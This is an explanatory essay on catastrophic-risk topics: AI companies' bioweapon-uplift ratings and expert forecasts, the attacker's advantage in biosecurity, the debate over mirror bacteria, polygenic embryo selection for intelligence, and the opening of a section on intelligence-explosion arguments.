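AI companies publish ratings of how dangerous their models could be. In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards called ASL-3. It said it could not rule out that the model would substantially help people with a basic scientific education make weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones. The next month OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said its coming models would probably give beginners meaningful help if somebody broke the safeguards, according to Moulange's *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*.

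Claude Opus 4 was one of the models in the trial. The result does not contradict Anthropic, because the trial would probably miss a doubling and so could not rule out substantial help either.

Anthropic has since made stronger claims. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached its next threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. The trial did not study well-resourced attackers, so its findings are compatible with Anthropic's claim about uplift.

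The companies make these ratings themselves, choosing the thresholds and deciding whether their products have crossed them. They have a commercial reason to play down a danger that would delay a release, and perhaps also a reason to advertise how powerful their models are. In August 2026 the lead author of a report by RAND, an American research organisation, told Axios that AI was advancing "really fast" in biology but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", which is roughly in line with Anthropic's view. Outsiders can't check either statement the way they can check a published trial.

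### Putting a number on the risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey in which 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of solving laboratory problems. Over ten years, a constant annual risk of 0.3 per cent adds up to about 3 per cent, and one of 1.5 per cent to about 14 per cent.

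Most of the participants thought AI would not do so well on the test until after 2030. But the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Those participants' forecasts were more than five years too late, on a question with a clear answer.

By the experts' own estimate, the risk should then have been about 1.5 per cent. Yet when Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about 2028, the median was still 0.3 per cent, and it fell to 0.2 per cent among those who answered again after seeing the trial's result. These forecasters were a different group, and their survey used a slightly broader definition that also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion of damage. Still, an event that the experts had expected to raise the risk fivefold seems to have made little difference to the estimates. Perhaps people are bad at predicting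 how evidence will change their minds, or they stopped trusting the test as a measure of danger. The trial gave them some reason to, since AI that did very well on written tests had helped little with laboratory work.

The forecasters also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their original answers running from 0.005 per cent to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. The base rate helps only a little. Parry and colleagues counted accidents as well as attacks, and many virologists think the influenza that reappeared in 1977 came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. By common estimates it killed several hundred thousand people. One such event in about eighty years would suggest a risk of just over 1 per cent a year, so 0.3 per cent is not obviously too high.

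The experts in the 2025 survey thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting round safeguards) and the law required sellers of made-to-order DNA to screen their customers and orders. Both measures aim to prevent an attack, which matters because a response afterwards may be too slow.

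### Why attack is faster than defence

Even if AI sped up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, it could still favour the attacker. Chan and colleagues point out that a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person.

Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND examined this imbalance in August 2025. Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarises their report, which gives the attacker four advantages:

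- A pathogen multiplies and travels faster than people can test, approve and deliver a vaccine.
- Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and staff cost billions, and much of that cost never ends.
- An attacker can choose one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or a new variant, but defenders have to prepare for all of them.
- An attacker can fail and try again, as Aum did, while a single success could be a global catastrophe.

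Defenders have more money, better laboratories and the freedom to work openly. Turner thinks this one advantage may shrink as the tools become cheaper.

The difference in speed is probably the most serious problem. An outbreak that doubles every week grows from 100 cases to about 100,000 in ten weeks, and to about 100 million in twenty if nothing slows it. Scientists can design an mRNA vaccine within hours of learning a pathogen's genetic sequence, and supporters of these vaccines argue in War on the Rocks (2026) that defence can therefore now keep pace with the development of weapons. But in 2020 most of the delay came after the design stage. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days in January, and no Western regulator authorised a Covid vaccine until December.

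The rest of RAND's list is less convincing. Few of the 1,500 pathogens could cause a pandemic, and a failed attempt can end in arrest. A pathogen that gets through the first line of defence can still be contained before it causes a catastrophe. In 2003 health workers stopped SARS after about 8,000 cases, without a vaccine, mainly by finding and isolating people who had it.

Many of the replies to RAND's argument therefore favour defences that don't depend on knowing the pathogen. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025) looks at physical protection for civilians, and Turner mentions cleaning air and surfaces. Cleaning a building's air can protect people from the first day of an outbreak, so how fast the virus spreads matters less. It also protects them from ordinary flu, which makes the expense easier to justify.

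Moulange agrees that biology favours the attacker and would fund tools that show whether somebody has engineered a pathogen and which laboratory it came from. These tools don't help an attacker, and they might deter a government that fears retaliation, though probably not a cult that expects the end of the world. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) describe a different kind of deterrence, in the hope that people will be less inclined to attack a country that can cope.

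The Washington Times (2025) reports that a team at Microsoft used freely available AI design tools to get past existing security checks on DNA orders, and then fixed the weakness. The bioengineer Drew Endy is not convinced that the fix will be enough. He does not know whether AI can more easily design a new harmful molecule or detect one that nobody has seen before, but he still thinks "biosecurity victory is possible". *You don't understand the offense defense balance* quotes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as saying that attack has the advantage in biology but that it is "conceivable" future technology could shift the balance towards defence.

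Moulange complains that few people check whether defensive tools reach the people who need them. Researchers often announce that a new AI tool will speed up vaccine development without asking vaccine developers whether they want it or can use it. He notes that trials of whether AI helps undergraduates with laboratory work have become fashionable, and he would like to see similar trials with professional defenders. These would at least show how much time AI saves them and which parts of the response remain as slow as before.

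## Mirror bacteria, a danger described before anyone can make it

Any germ that people can engineer today is made of the same kinds of molecules as its victims, so their immune systems have some way to recognise it. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science*, and in a 299-page technical report, that this might not be true of a bacterium made of mirror-image molecules. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), the *Science* article, argued that such a bacterium could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and that nobody should make one. No one can make one yet, so the argument rests on inference from experiments with things smaller than a bacterium.

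### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, a property chemists call chirality. Living things use almost entirely left-handed amino acids in their proteins and right-handed sugars in their DNA, and nobody knows why. Enzymes and immune cells recognise molecules largely by shape, so the mirror form of a molecule often fits them badly or not at all. For example, people can taste left-handed glucose but cannot digest it, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

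In a mirror bacterium, every molecule that has a handedness would be the mirror image of the usual one. Alone in a flask with suitable food, it would grow just like the ordinary version, because the laws of chemistry are almost identical for both forms. Differences would appear when it interacted with other living things. It cannot evolve from existing life, because evolution works in small steps and would have to reverse all these molecules at once.

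The argument for danger has five premises:

1. Somebody could build such a cell.
2. It could feed itself outside the laboratory.
3. Immune systems would largely miss it.
4. Predators and viruses would not keep its numbers down.
5. Nobody could recall it.

### Building one, and how long that might take

Chemists made the first mirror protein in 1992, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026, MIT Technology Review). They can now make large, working mirror proteins and strands of mirror DNA thousands of letters long. But nobody has assembled a fully living cell, mirror or ordinary, from non-living parts. The nearest thing is SpudCell, which researchers at the University of Minnesota reported in 2026. It copied its own genome, grew and divided for a few generations, but it is not alive in the usual sense, according to The Straits Times.

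The prediction that somebody will eventually build a mirror cell is therefore an extrapolation from two lines of research. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, told Ornes that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He may not disagree much with the people giving the warning, since they don't expect a mirror cell soon either.

Adamala and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the ability to make mirror bacteria was probably at least a decade away. Two of them later gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, RAND, November 2026) gives the same range. The 2024 estimate sets only an earliest date, about 2034, and a mirror cell before then would prove it wrong. RAND's range runs from 2036 to 2056, but RAND says only that scientists "might" be able to make one in that time, which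 is almost impossible to score without a probability. The earliest date also moved from about 2034 to 2036 in two years, which suggests that "a decade" is a round number rather than a calculated one.

James Smith, who directs a charity that studies the risk, told 80,000 Hours that people estimate making mirror bacteria would cost 500 million to a billion dollars, a few per cent of what the first atomic bombs cost. A government or a very rich person could pay that, but the kind of lone attacker people worry about with engineered viruses could not.

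### Finding food

Some nutrients have no handedness, and experiments show that common gut bacteria can live on them, so mirror versions of those bacteria should be able to as well. Such nutrients exist in soil, fresh water and inside animals. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, accept that a mirror bacterium couldn't use most of the richest food and would very likely grow slowly, but they don't think it would starve.

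Whether mirror bacteria would spread depends on how fast they divide and how fast they die. Suppose ordinary bacteria in a pond each divide once a day on average, and viruses, predators and other causes kill them at the same rate, so the population stays level. Mirror bacteria might divide only a quarter as often, or 0.25 times a day. If their death rate were 0.15 a day, their numbers would still grow by about a tenth each day and double in about a week, but at a death rate of 0.3 they would die out. Nobody has measured either rate for a mirror cell, and a fairly small error in estimating one of them could reverse the conclusion.

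Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* reports a modelling study suggesting that ordinary microbes would outcompete mirror cells in the wild. Other researchers replied that the study may still underestimate the danger, according to Developments Today's *New modeling work does not end the argument over mirror life*. The study is a good reason to doubt that mirror bacteria would overrun lakes and soils. It is less reassuring about blood and other tissues, where bacteria have few competitors and the immune system normally kills them.

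### Getting past the immune system

An immune response usually starts when certain cells detect molecules typical of germs. Those cells swallow the germ, cut up its proteins and display the pieces to other cells, which then help to produce antibodies. Nearly every step depends on molecules fitting together. In experiments, mirror proteins resist being cut up and do not reliably cause the body to make antibodies. Researchers infer that a whole mirror bacterium would evade the immune system in the same way.

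The usual objection is that antibodies can fit almost any shape. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, told Ornes that this was his first reaction. He changed his mind when he looked at the steps that come before antibodies, and he co-wrote the *Science* article. Some evidence does support the objection. The anthrax bacterium has a coat made of a right-handed amino acid, and a vaccine based on that coat produced antibodies that helped immune cells swallow the bacteria. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, conclude that the immune system is not completely defenceless, though they would not want to rely on this response alone. Immune cells can also swallow latex beads and asbestos, which have no biological handedness to recognise.

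Cooper and Sweere explain that how much these exceptions matter depends on how the defences are connected. If four steps must happen in sequence and each works a tenth as well as usual, the response is one ten-thousandth of its normal strength. When four defences work separately, one that still works fully may be enough. The immune system has both arrangements. Cooper and Sweere point to two rare genetic disorders, one that disables much of the detection step and one that disables the display of protein pieces. Each kills 40 per cent or more of patients despite aggressive treatment, and mirror molecules would probably impair more steps than either disorder does.

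However, those patients die of ordinary germs, which have molecules for sticking to human cells, invading them and poisoning them. These molecules also depend on shape, and Cooper and Sweere concede that they "would likely fail in mirror form". *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language article from kz24.news, reports that British science advisers have raised the same uncertainty. Cooper and Sweere reply that bacteria can get into the body without such molecules, because they regularly leak through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system clears them. A mirror bacterium that nothing cleared could do harm just by multiplying. This is plausible, but nobody knows how fast it would grow on the food available in human tissue, or how well the remaining defences would cope.

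### No predators and no recall

The premise about viruses is the most secure of the five. Viruses kill more bacteria than anything else, and they work by getting a cell to read their genes, which a mirror cell could not do. The single-celled predators that eat bacteria are less certain to fail. They might swallow mirror bacteria without being able to digest them, but Cooper and Sweere think they could evolve the ability, though probably only after mirror bacteria had become common. In one experiment, mirror DNA was still readable after a year in pond water, while ordinary DNA lasted a day. That result covers only the molecule. A living cell can also die of cold or drought, and being mirrored would hardly protect it from either.

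Nobody has ever removed a widespread bacterium from the environment. Scientists could make mirror viruses to kill mirror bacteria, but according to the technical report, which Hanks quotes in The Debrief, these have "little realistic prospect" of preventing large and irreversible harm. A few existing antibiotics should still work, because they have no handedness or contain both forms, but antibiotics normally need help from the immune system to clear an infection. mRNA vaccines, which scientists can design in hours, would not help, because the patient's cells would use them to make proteins of the ordinary handedness.

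This premise matters only if the bacterium can establish itself. Imperiale and Casadevall raise the possibility that mirror microbes already exist unnoticed, since researchers cannot grow most microbes in the laboratory. If so, other life has been surviving alongside them. They acknowledge that they have no evidence for this.

Michael Kay, who co-wrote the *Science* article, said there was too little information for a definitive estimate of the risk, according to IFLScience. Any estimate depends heavily on the probability given to each of the five premises. If each has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the probability that all five hold is 33 per cent. At 50 per cent each, the probability is 3 per cent. These numbers are only illustrations, and serious harm might not require all five premises to hold. A mirror bacterium that spread only among farm animals, or only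 in a few habitats, would still be a disaster.

### People who had wanted to build it

Some of the 38 authors had earlier hoped to create mirror life. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were among their favourites. John Glass, who was there, told Ornes that "everybody" thought the idea was cool. The foundation then awarded $3 million for work towards mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Kate Adamala, the *Science* article's first author, shared that grant and now says she is embarrassed that she wasn't the first to raise the risks.

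Their change of mind makes them more credible, because they gave up a project that had brought them money and prestige. They also tried to prove themselves wrong. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took his worries to the Stanford microbiologist David Relman in 2022, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman then put the same worries to ecologists and immunologists, and none of them could reassure him.

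But their history also shows how badly experts can misjudge a danger outside their own speciality. Glass recalls that nobody at the 2019 meeting was an immunologist or a specialist in infectious disease. Chemists at Purdue University had pointed out in the 1990s that ordinary life could not attack an escaped mirror organism, but nobody followed this up. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* reports that George Church, another of the 38, had co-written a book, *Regenesis*, that treated mirror life as safely separate from the rest of biology. In the warning, the same lack of interaction with ordinary organisms is the reason nothing would stop mirror ones.

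Giving up the goal was also fairly cheap. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate and co-author, told Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that the other motive for making such an organism was "just that it's a challenge". The magazine adds that chemists no longer need mirror cells to mass-produce mirror molecules. (Imperiale and Casadevall say large-scale production of mirror proteins is still difficult, so the benefit may not be quite zero.)

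Much of the later support is not independent. Cooper is one of the 38, and Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the charity that Smith directs. One of the charity's funders, Coefficient Giving, paid for Esvelt's early research when it was called Open Philanthropy. Support from Imperiale and Casadevall is stronger evidence, because neither is among the 38 and they applied a test they had devised years earlier for risky experiments on germs. Its criteria are whether the research would help protect humanity from a serious threat, whether suitable experts have weighed its benefits and risks, and whether scientists can keep those risks small. Imperiale and Casadevall conclude that making mirror organisms fails the test and that the risks currently far outweigh the benefits. But they mostly take the biological case from Adamala and colleagues without testing it themselves.

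Opinion outside the group is divided. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, collected answers from specialists that ranged from "not at all" to "terrified". Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas, told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382 on my list" of threats to the human race, but he wants the research and discussion to continue.

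### The response by late 2026

By April 2025, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had backed a call for rules to prevent the creation of mirror life. Scientists held conferences in Paris and Manchester that year and in Singapore in September 2026. In March 2026, the scientific advisory board of the UN Secretary-General called the risks "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum on how to govern them. UNESCO's bioethics committee asked for a precautionary worldwide moratorium.

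In July the United States classed the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous research that federal money may not support. At the end of that month, *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) still said that governments had not set out policy responses. The funding rule is a modest response that doesn't bind private laboratories, and no international treaty forbids the work.

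Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises a fuller strategy that RAND published in July. RAND wants the United States to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is trying. RAND also wants it to work openly with China, because secrecy or a bloc of allies might start a race. This restraint is easier to ask for than restraint over the atomic bomb was, because a mirror bacterium would give its owner no decisive lead and would threaten the owner's own people and crops too. RAND still worries that someone might mistake it for a weapon they could control.

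Almost nobody defends making mirror bacteria, so the dispute is over the research that leads towards them. Mirror molecules are useful because the body breaks them down slowly. One drug for dialysis patients consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. Adamala and colleagues would leave most such research unrestricted but would stop anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins for a cell. Adamala herself sees a natural limit at mirror ribosomes, which would make mirror proteins. Zhu objects that mirror ribosomes could produce medicines more efficiently than chemistry does, and that they are far from being a living organism. A strict limit would hurt his own field, but it would also hurt some patients. In a Straits Times article, organisers of the Singapore conference suggest increasing scrutiny in stages as research gets closer to a cell that can copy itself.

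### Whether anyone could learn from mistakes

Regulators usually learn from small accidents before they face large ones. RAND says this will not work for mirror life, because there are few reliable early warnings and containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment.

That is too strong a claim about the first cell. Cooper and Sweere expect the first mirror microbes to be fragile and to survive only under exact laboratory conditions. A cell like that in a sealed flask would be unlikely to start an epidemic, and its makers could destroy it. But they could not take back the knowledge that it can be done, or the method, which others could copy and improve. The Americans had the same problem after Hiroshima, when the most valuable secret about the bomb, that it could be built, was already public. Published work on mirror molecules and synthetic cells gives some early warning,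 because it shows roughly how far off a mirror bacterium is, though a secret or private project could be further ahead.

RAND is right about a release. If the second, third and fourth premises are true, people might never get to study another mistake after the first escape of a hardy strain. Accidents happen even in secure laboratories. Cooper and Sweere cite a count of about 70 incidents between 1975 and 2016 in which human activity exposed people to dangerous germs, most of them accidental.

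But researchers can also learn about the danger without making a mirror organism that someone could release. They can try to grow ordinary bacteria on mirror nutrients, since those bacteria face much the same problem as mirror bacteria on ordinary food. They can also test how immune cells respond to mirror molecules. If ordinary bacteria starved on realistic mirror diets, or immune cells reacted strongly, the case for danger would be much weaker. The opposite results would strengthen it. Neither kind of test can reproduce a whole ecosystem, so some uncertainty will remain as long as nobody builds the organism.

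## Raising human intelligence through embryo selection

Besides producing destructive organisms such as engineered viruses and mirror bacteria, biology might make some people much better at science, business or war. Vinge listed improving the human brain as one of his four routes to a superhuman intellect. Embryo selection is the method closest to doing this. In in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and implant one of the embryos. Clinics have long tested embryos for serious genetic diseases before choosing one, and a few American companies now also rank them by predicted intelligence.

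### The best of ten

Sickle-cell disease comes from a fault in a single gene, but thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, nearly all of them very slightly. Researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their test results to estimate how much each variant tends to raise or lower the result. A polygenic score adds up the variants in one person or embryo, weighting each by its estimated effect.

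Siblings get different scores because each inherits a random half of each parent's genes. The average benefit of choosing the embryo with the highest score is

gain = *e*(*n*) × *s*

Here *s*, the usable spread, is the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of the siblings' predicted IQs. *e*(*n*) is how many standard deviations the highest of *n* random draws lies above the average. It is 0.56 for two embryos, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. It then grows slowly, reaching about 3.2 for a thousand, because an extra embryo raises the maximum only if it scores higher than all the others.

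*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) gives the best-known estimates of how much embryo selection could raise IQ. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post that discusses their tables, Shulman and Bostrom set the usable spread among embryos at a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten embryos would be expected to exceed the average by 1.54 standard deviations, which is 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points.

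The 7.5 is optimistic because it assumes that a score can predict half the variance (the standard deviation squared) in IQ, and nobody could predict close to that much in 2014. IQ tests have a standard deviation of 15, and siblings have only half the genetic variance of the whole population. If a score predicts a share *R* of the variance in IQ, the usable spread is therefore 15 × √(*R*/2), which is 7.5 when *R* is a half. Even assuming a score that good, Shulman and Bostrom thought the effects of embryo selection alone over the next 50 years would be significant but "likely not drastic", though large effects could build up over several generations.

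### With real scores

In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) made the same calculation with an existing polygenic score, which predicted 4.3 per cent of the variance in intelligence among 919 young Greek men. They paired the men's genomes at random and simulated ten embryos for each of 500 pairs. The top-scoring embryo came out about 3 IQ points above the average of its siblings. With five embryos, a typical number for one round of IVF, the gain was about 2.5 points.

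The gain grows with the square root of *R*, so a score has to predict four times as much variance to double the gain. Karavani and colleagues expected researchers to need data on about ten million people to gain 7 IQ points by selecting one of ten embryos.

In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics, backed by Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, claimed to have reached that figure with data on about 500,000 people. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that the company advertised "14 IQ points", which is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents who didn't test would get an average embryo, so the gain is half that, about 7 points (or 5 with five embryos). Nucleus says its score accounts for about 19 per cent of the variance in underlying ability when tested on siblings. If *R* is 0.19, the formula gives 7.1 points, so the company's arithmetic is right and the dispute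 is over whether the 19 per cent is correct.

Two earlier analyses estimated the most that any score based on common variants could achieve. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a long online cost-benefit study from 2016 and 2017, put the limit at 9 points from ten embryos. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay critical of the industry, put it at 6 points.

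| Estimate | Variance the score predicts | Gain from ten embryos |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | About 50% (assumed) | 11.5 points |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | 33% (upper limit) | 9 points |
| Nucleus, 2026 | 19% (company's figure) | 7 points |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* | 14% (upper limit) | 6 points |
| Karavani and colleagues | About 4% | 3 points |

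Nucleus appears to have beaten the lower of the two limits, perhaps mostly because it corrected for noise in its test and the critical essay did not. The test takes only a few minutes, and people's scores on two attempts have a correlation of only about 0.6. Without the correction, the 19 per cent would be about 11.5 per cent, and the gain would be about 5.5 points. The correction is standard, and it is reasonable if parents care more about ability than about one short test. But the 19 per cent comes from the company that sells the service.

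All these figures also assume that the chosen embryo becomes a baby. Some embryos don't survive freezing, fail to implant or miscarry, and then the parents have to use the second or third best. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* modelled such losses for two groups of real IVF patients and estimated a gain of between 0.4 and 0.7 points, compared with about 3 points for ten embryos if every embryo would become a baby. Part of the drop is because the patients often had fewer than ten embryos to choose from.

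### What geneticists accept

Most geneticists would accept that selecting embryos by genetic score can raise average intelligence a little. They object much more to what companies imply about a particular child. A week before Nucleus's announcement, the US advertising industry's watchdog told the company to stop implying that it could accurately pick out the embryo with the highest IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal.

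The watchdog could be right even if Nucleus's figure of 7 points is also correct. Karavani and colleagues studied 28 large families with adult children, using a genetic score that predicted about a quarter of the variance in height, which is more than Nucleus claims for intelligence. The highest-scoring child was the tallest in only 7 families and was shorter than the family average in 5.

Turley (2021) gives an example of how accurate figures can mislead. Advocates asked people to imagine one embryo with a score in the top fifth and another in the bottom fifth, and pointed out that the first was about five times as likely to finish college. But the chance that a couple has such a pair to choose from is below 3 per cent.

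In December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine, the main body for fertility doctors in the United States, called this kind of screening "nascent and unproven" and said clinics should not use it yet. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) says that professional bodies have pushed back against the companies and that scientists are divided.

### Families, ancestry and side effects

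The two upper limits in the table differ largely because one comes from unrelated people and the other from siblings. Parents pass on their genes and also choose their children's neighbourhood and school, so a score built from unrelated people picks up some of the effect of a good home. That part of the score is useless for choosing between embryos that would all grow up in the same home. Nucleus tested its score on siblings, which is the right way to deal with this problem.

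Those siblings all had European ancestry. Scores are much less accurate in populations unlike the one that supplied the data, partly because they rely mostly on variants that sit near the ones affecting the trait, and which variants occur together differs between populations. A couple with Nigerian or Korean ancestry would probably get a smaller gain for the same price.

Many variants also affect more than one trait. Karavani and colleagues note that the variants linked to higher intelligence are also linked to a lower risk of most psychiatric disorders but a higher risk of autism and anorexia. Breeding dairy cattle for yield and chickens for growth led to serious health problems in the animals. Choosing one embryo out of five or ten shifts each trait only slightly, so the side effects should be small too, but they would be a much bigger worry with methods that promise large gains. Parents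 can include health in the ranking, but this reduces the gain in intelligence. If they give equal weight to four unrelated traits, the gain on each is half what it would be if they selected for that trait alone.

Access is very unequal. City News Service's *Super babies?* puts a full cycle of sequencing, scoring and selection at $50,000 to $200,000 and describes the customers as mostly Silicon Valley executives and investors. If rich families used it in every generation and others couldn't, the intelligence gap between them would widen each time. That is a serious objection, but the change would take a century, leaving time to subsidise the service or ban it. In 2019, much of Europe already allowed embryo testing only for serious medical conditions, while the United States had no such limit.

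### Larger jumps

The simplest way to get a larger gain is to have more embryos. Biologists have turned mouse stem cells into working eggs, and if they could do the same with human skin or blood cells, a couple might choose from hundreds of embryos. Choosing from five hundred would give about 14 points with the score Nucleus claims to have, twice the gain from ten. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* reported that researchers were talking about helping infertile couples this way in five or ten years. About ten years later, the company Conception is still trying to make human eggs from blood cells.

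Shulman and Bostrom described iterated embryo selection, a more powerful use of the same technology. Technicians would choose the best embryos, take stem cells from them, turn those into eggs and sperm, and combine these to make new embryos. They would then repeat the process, perhaps every six months. If each round added 7 points, four rounds would add 28 in two years, whereas four ordinary human generations take about a century. The later rounds would probably add less, because selection reduces the genetic variation it depends on and the score becomes less accurate as genes recombine.

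Repeated embryo selection needs a reliable way to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells in every round, which nobody has. *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, a guide by a supporter, also devotes several sections to the chemical marks on DNA that control which genes are active. The body resets these marks when it makes eggs and sperm, and cells that skip part of that process may produce an unhealthy child. The final embryo would also have many ancestors, so the couple who raised it might be only distantly related to it, and some parents would refuse for that reason alone.

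Editing many genes at once would not depend on the number of embryos available, and it could introduce variants that neither parent has. In 2018 a Chinese researcher announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited, but he had targeted only one gene. Raising intelligence would take many edits because each adds so little. If each added a fifth of a point, a gain of 10 points would take 50 edits, all in the right place and with no damage elsewhere. Geneticists also mostly don't know which variants to edit. A score can use a variant that has no effect itself but is usually inherited with one that does, whereas editing that variant would do nothing. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, another company that ranks embryos, says such editing "may be quite a few years away", according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. His company sells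 embryo selection, so he has some interest in saying this, but the technical obstacles support his view.

### Waiting for the children

A couple who choose an embryo at the end of 2026 will have a baby in 2027, and the child could start doing research in about 2050. City News Service reports that only hundreds of screened children existed in 2025, and most of their parents may have cared more about disease than about intelligence.

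Suppose uptake were far quicker than that, and from 2027 one baby in ten was selected as an embryo and gained the full 7 points. (*Embryo Selection For Intelligence* argues that use in the United States would probably never pass about 10 per cent, because IVF is so unpleasant.) The average IQ of each year's babies would rise by 0.7 points. People work for about 45 years, so the average across the whole workforce would not rise by that much until the 2090s. In many countries, average scores on IQ tests rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century without any selection. At that rate, a gain of 0.7 points takes a little over two years.

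Selection would have a larger effect on the number of very able people. By Nucleus's figures, choosing from ten embryos would raise the chance of an IQ above 145 from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 220. Steve Hsu, a co-founder of the screening company Genomic Prediction, describes a similar ratio in Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, where he imagines a child with a "three times higher chance of getting admitted to MIT". If one birth in ten involved selection, roughly a quarter more people with IQs above 145 would be born each year. That could matter a great deal for science, but the effect would still begin around 2050 and build up over decades.

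Iterated selection is the only proposal here that could produce a large step within a few years. In dairy cattle, selection by DNA succeeded mostly because it shortened the generations, since breeders could judge a bull at birth instead of waiting for his daughters to give milk. But children selected this way would still have to grow up and be educated before they could work as scientists. If a government produced a thousand extraordinary children in 2040, its rivals would have about twenty years to find out, copy the method or agree on rules. A rival that started five years late would be about five years behind when the children grew up, an uncomfortable gap but hardly a decisive one.

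Embryo selection can't raise human intelligence suddenly, because the selected children have to grow up first. Better genetic scores, cheaper IVF and laboratory-grown eggs would make the eventual change larger but wouldn't remove this delay. A treatment that greatly improved adult brains would remove it, but neither selecting nor editing embryos can do that. An AI system doesn't need to grow up, so its makers can use it to help build its successor within months.

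## The intelligence explosion, its argument and its equations

I. J. Good set out the argument for an intelligence explosion in a few lines in 1965, and Vinge took the idea from him. Economists and AI researchers have since turned the argument into equations and begun to estimate the numbers that go into them.

### Good's argument

In the passage that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* quotes, Good reasons roughly as follows:

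1. Somebody builds a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine could design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. So there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

(Good leaves step 4 unstated, and Toby Ord, who wrote the paper, supplies it.) It is reasonable to think the machine could improve on itself, because people designed it and it is a better designer than they are. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it might not, because his argument leaves out how much better each new machine is and how long it takes to build. Suppose the first successor is better by one point, the next by half a point, the next by a quarter, and so on. Every machine is better than its maker, but the total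 gain never reaches two points.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, criticise Good's "unquestionably" for a similar reason. There may be no explosion if ideas get harder to find or the research runs short of something else it needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that better performance on general tasks may not help with the research activities that limit AI progress.

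Writers also define an intelligence explosion differently. Cunningham and colleagues define it as AI capabilities reaching infinity in a finite time. Chan and colleagues use the term for something much weaker, AI compressing years of progress into months or less, and that is the sense used here.

### Millions of artificial researchers

Chan and colleagues' argument requires a less capable AI than Good's did. The AI has to do AI research as well as people do, but it doesn't have to surpass anyone at law or poetry. Matching human researchers is enough because a company could then run a huge number of copies. These copies would build better AI, which would amount to a still larger workforce, and so on. The paper concentrates on software because a company can use a software improvement in its research almost at once, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

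Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the AI workforce from OpenAI's computers, which can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people who now do this work at the leading companies. They assume that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

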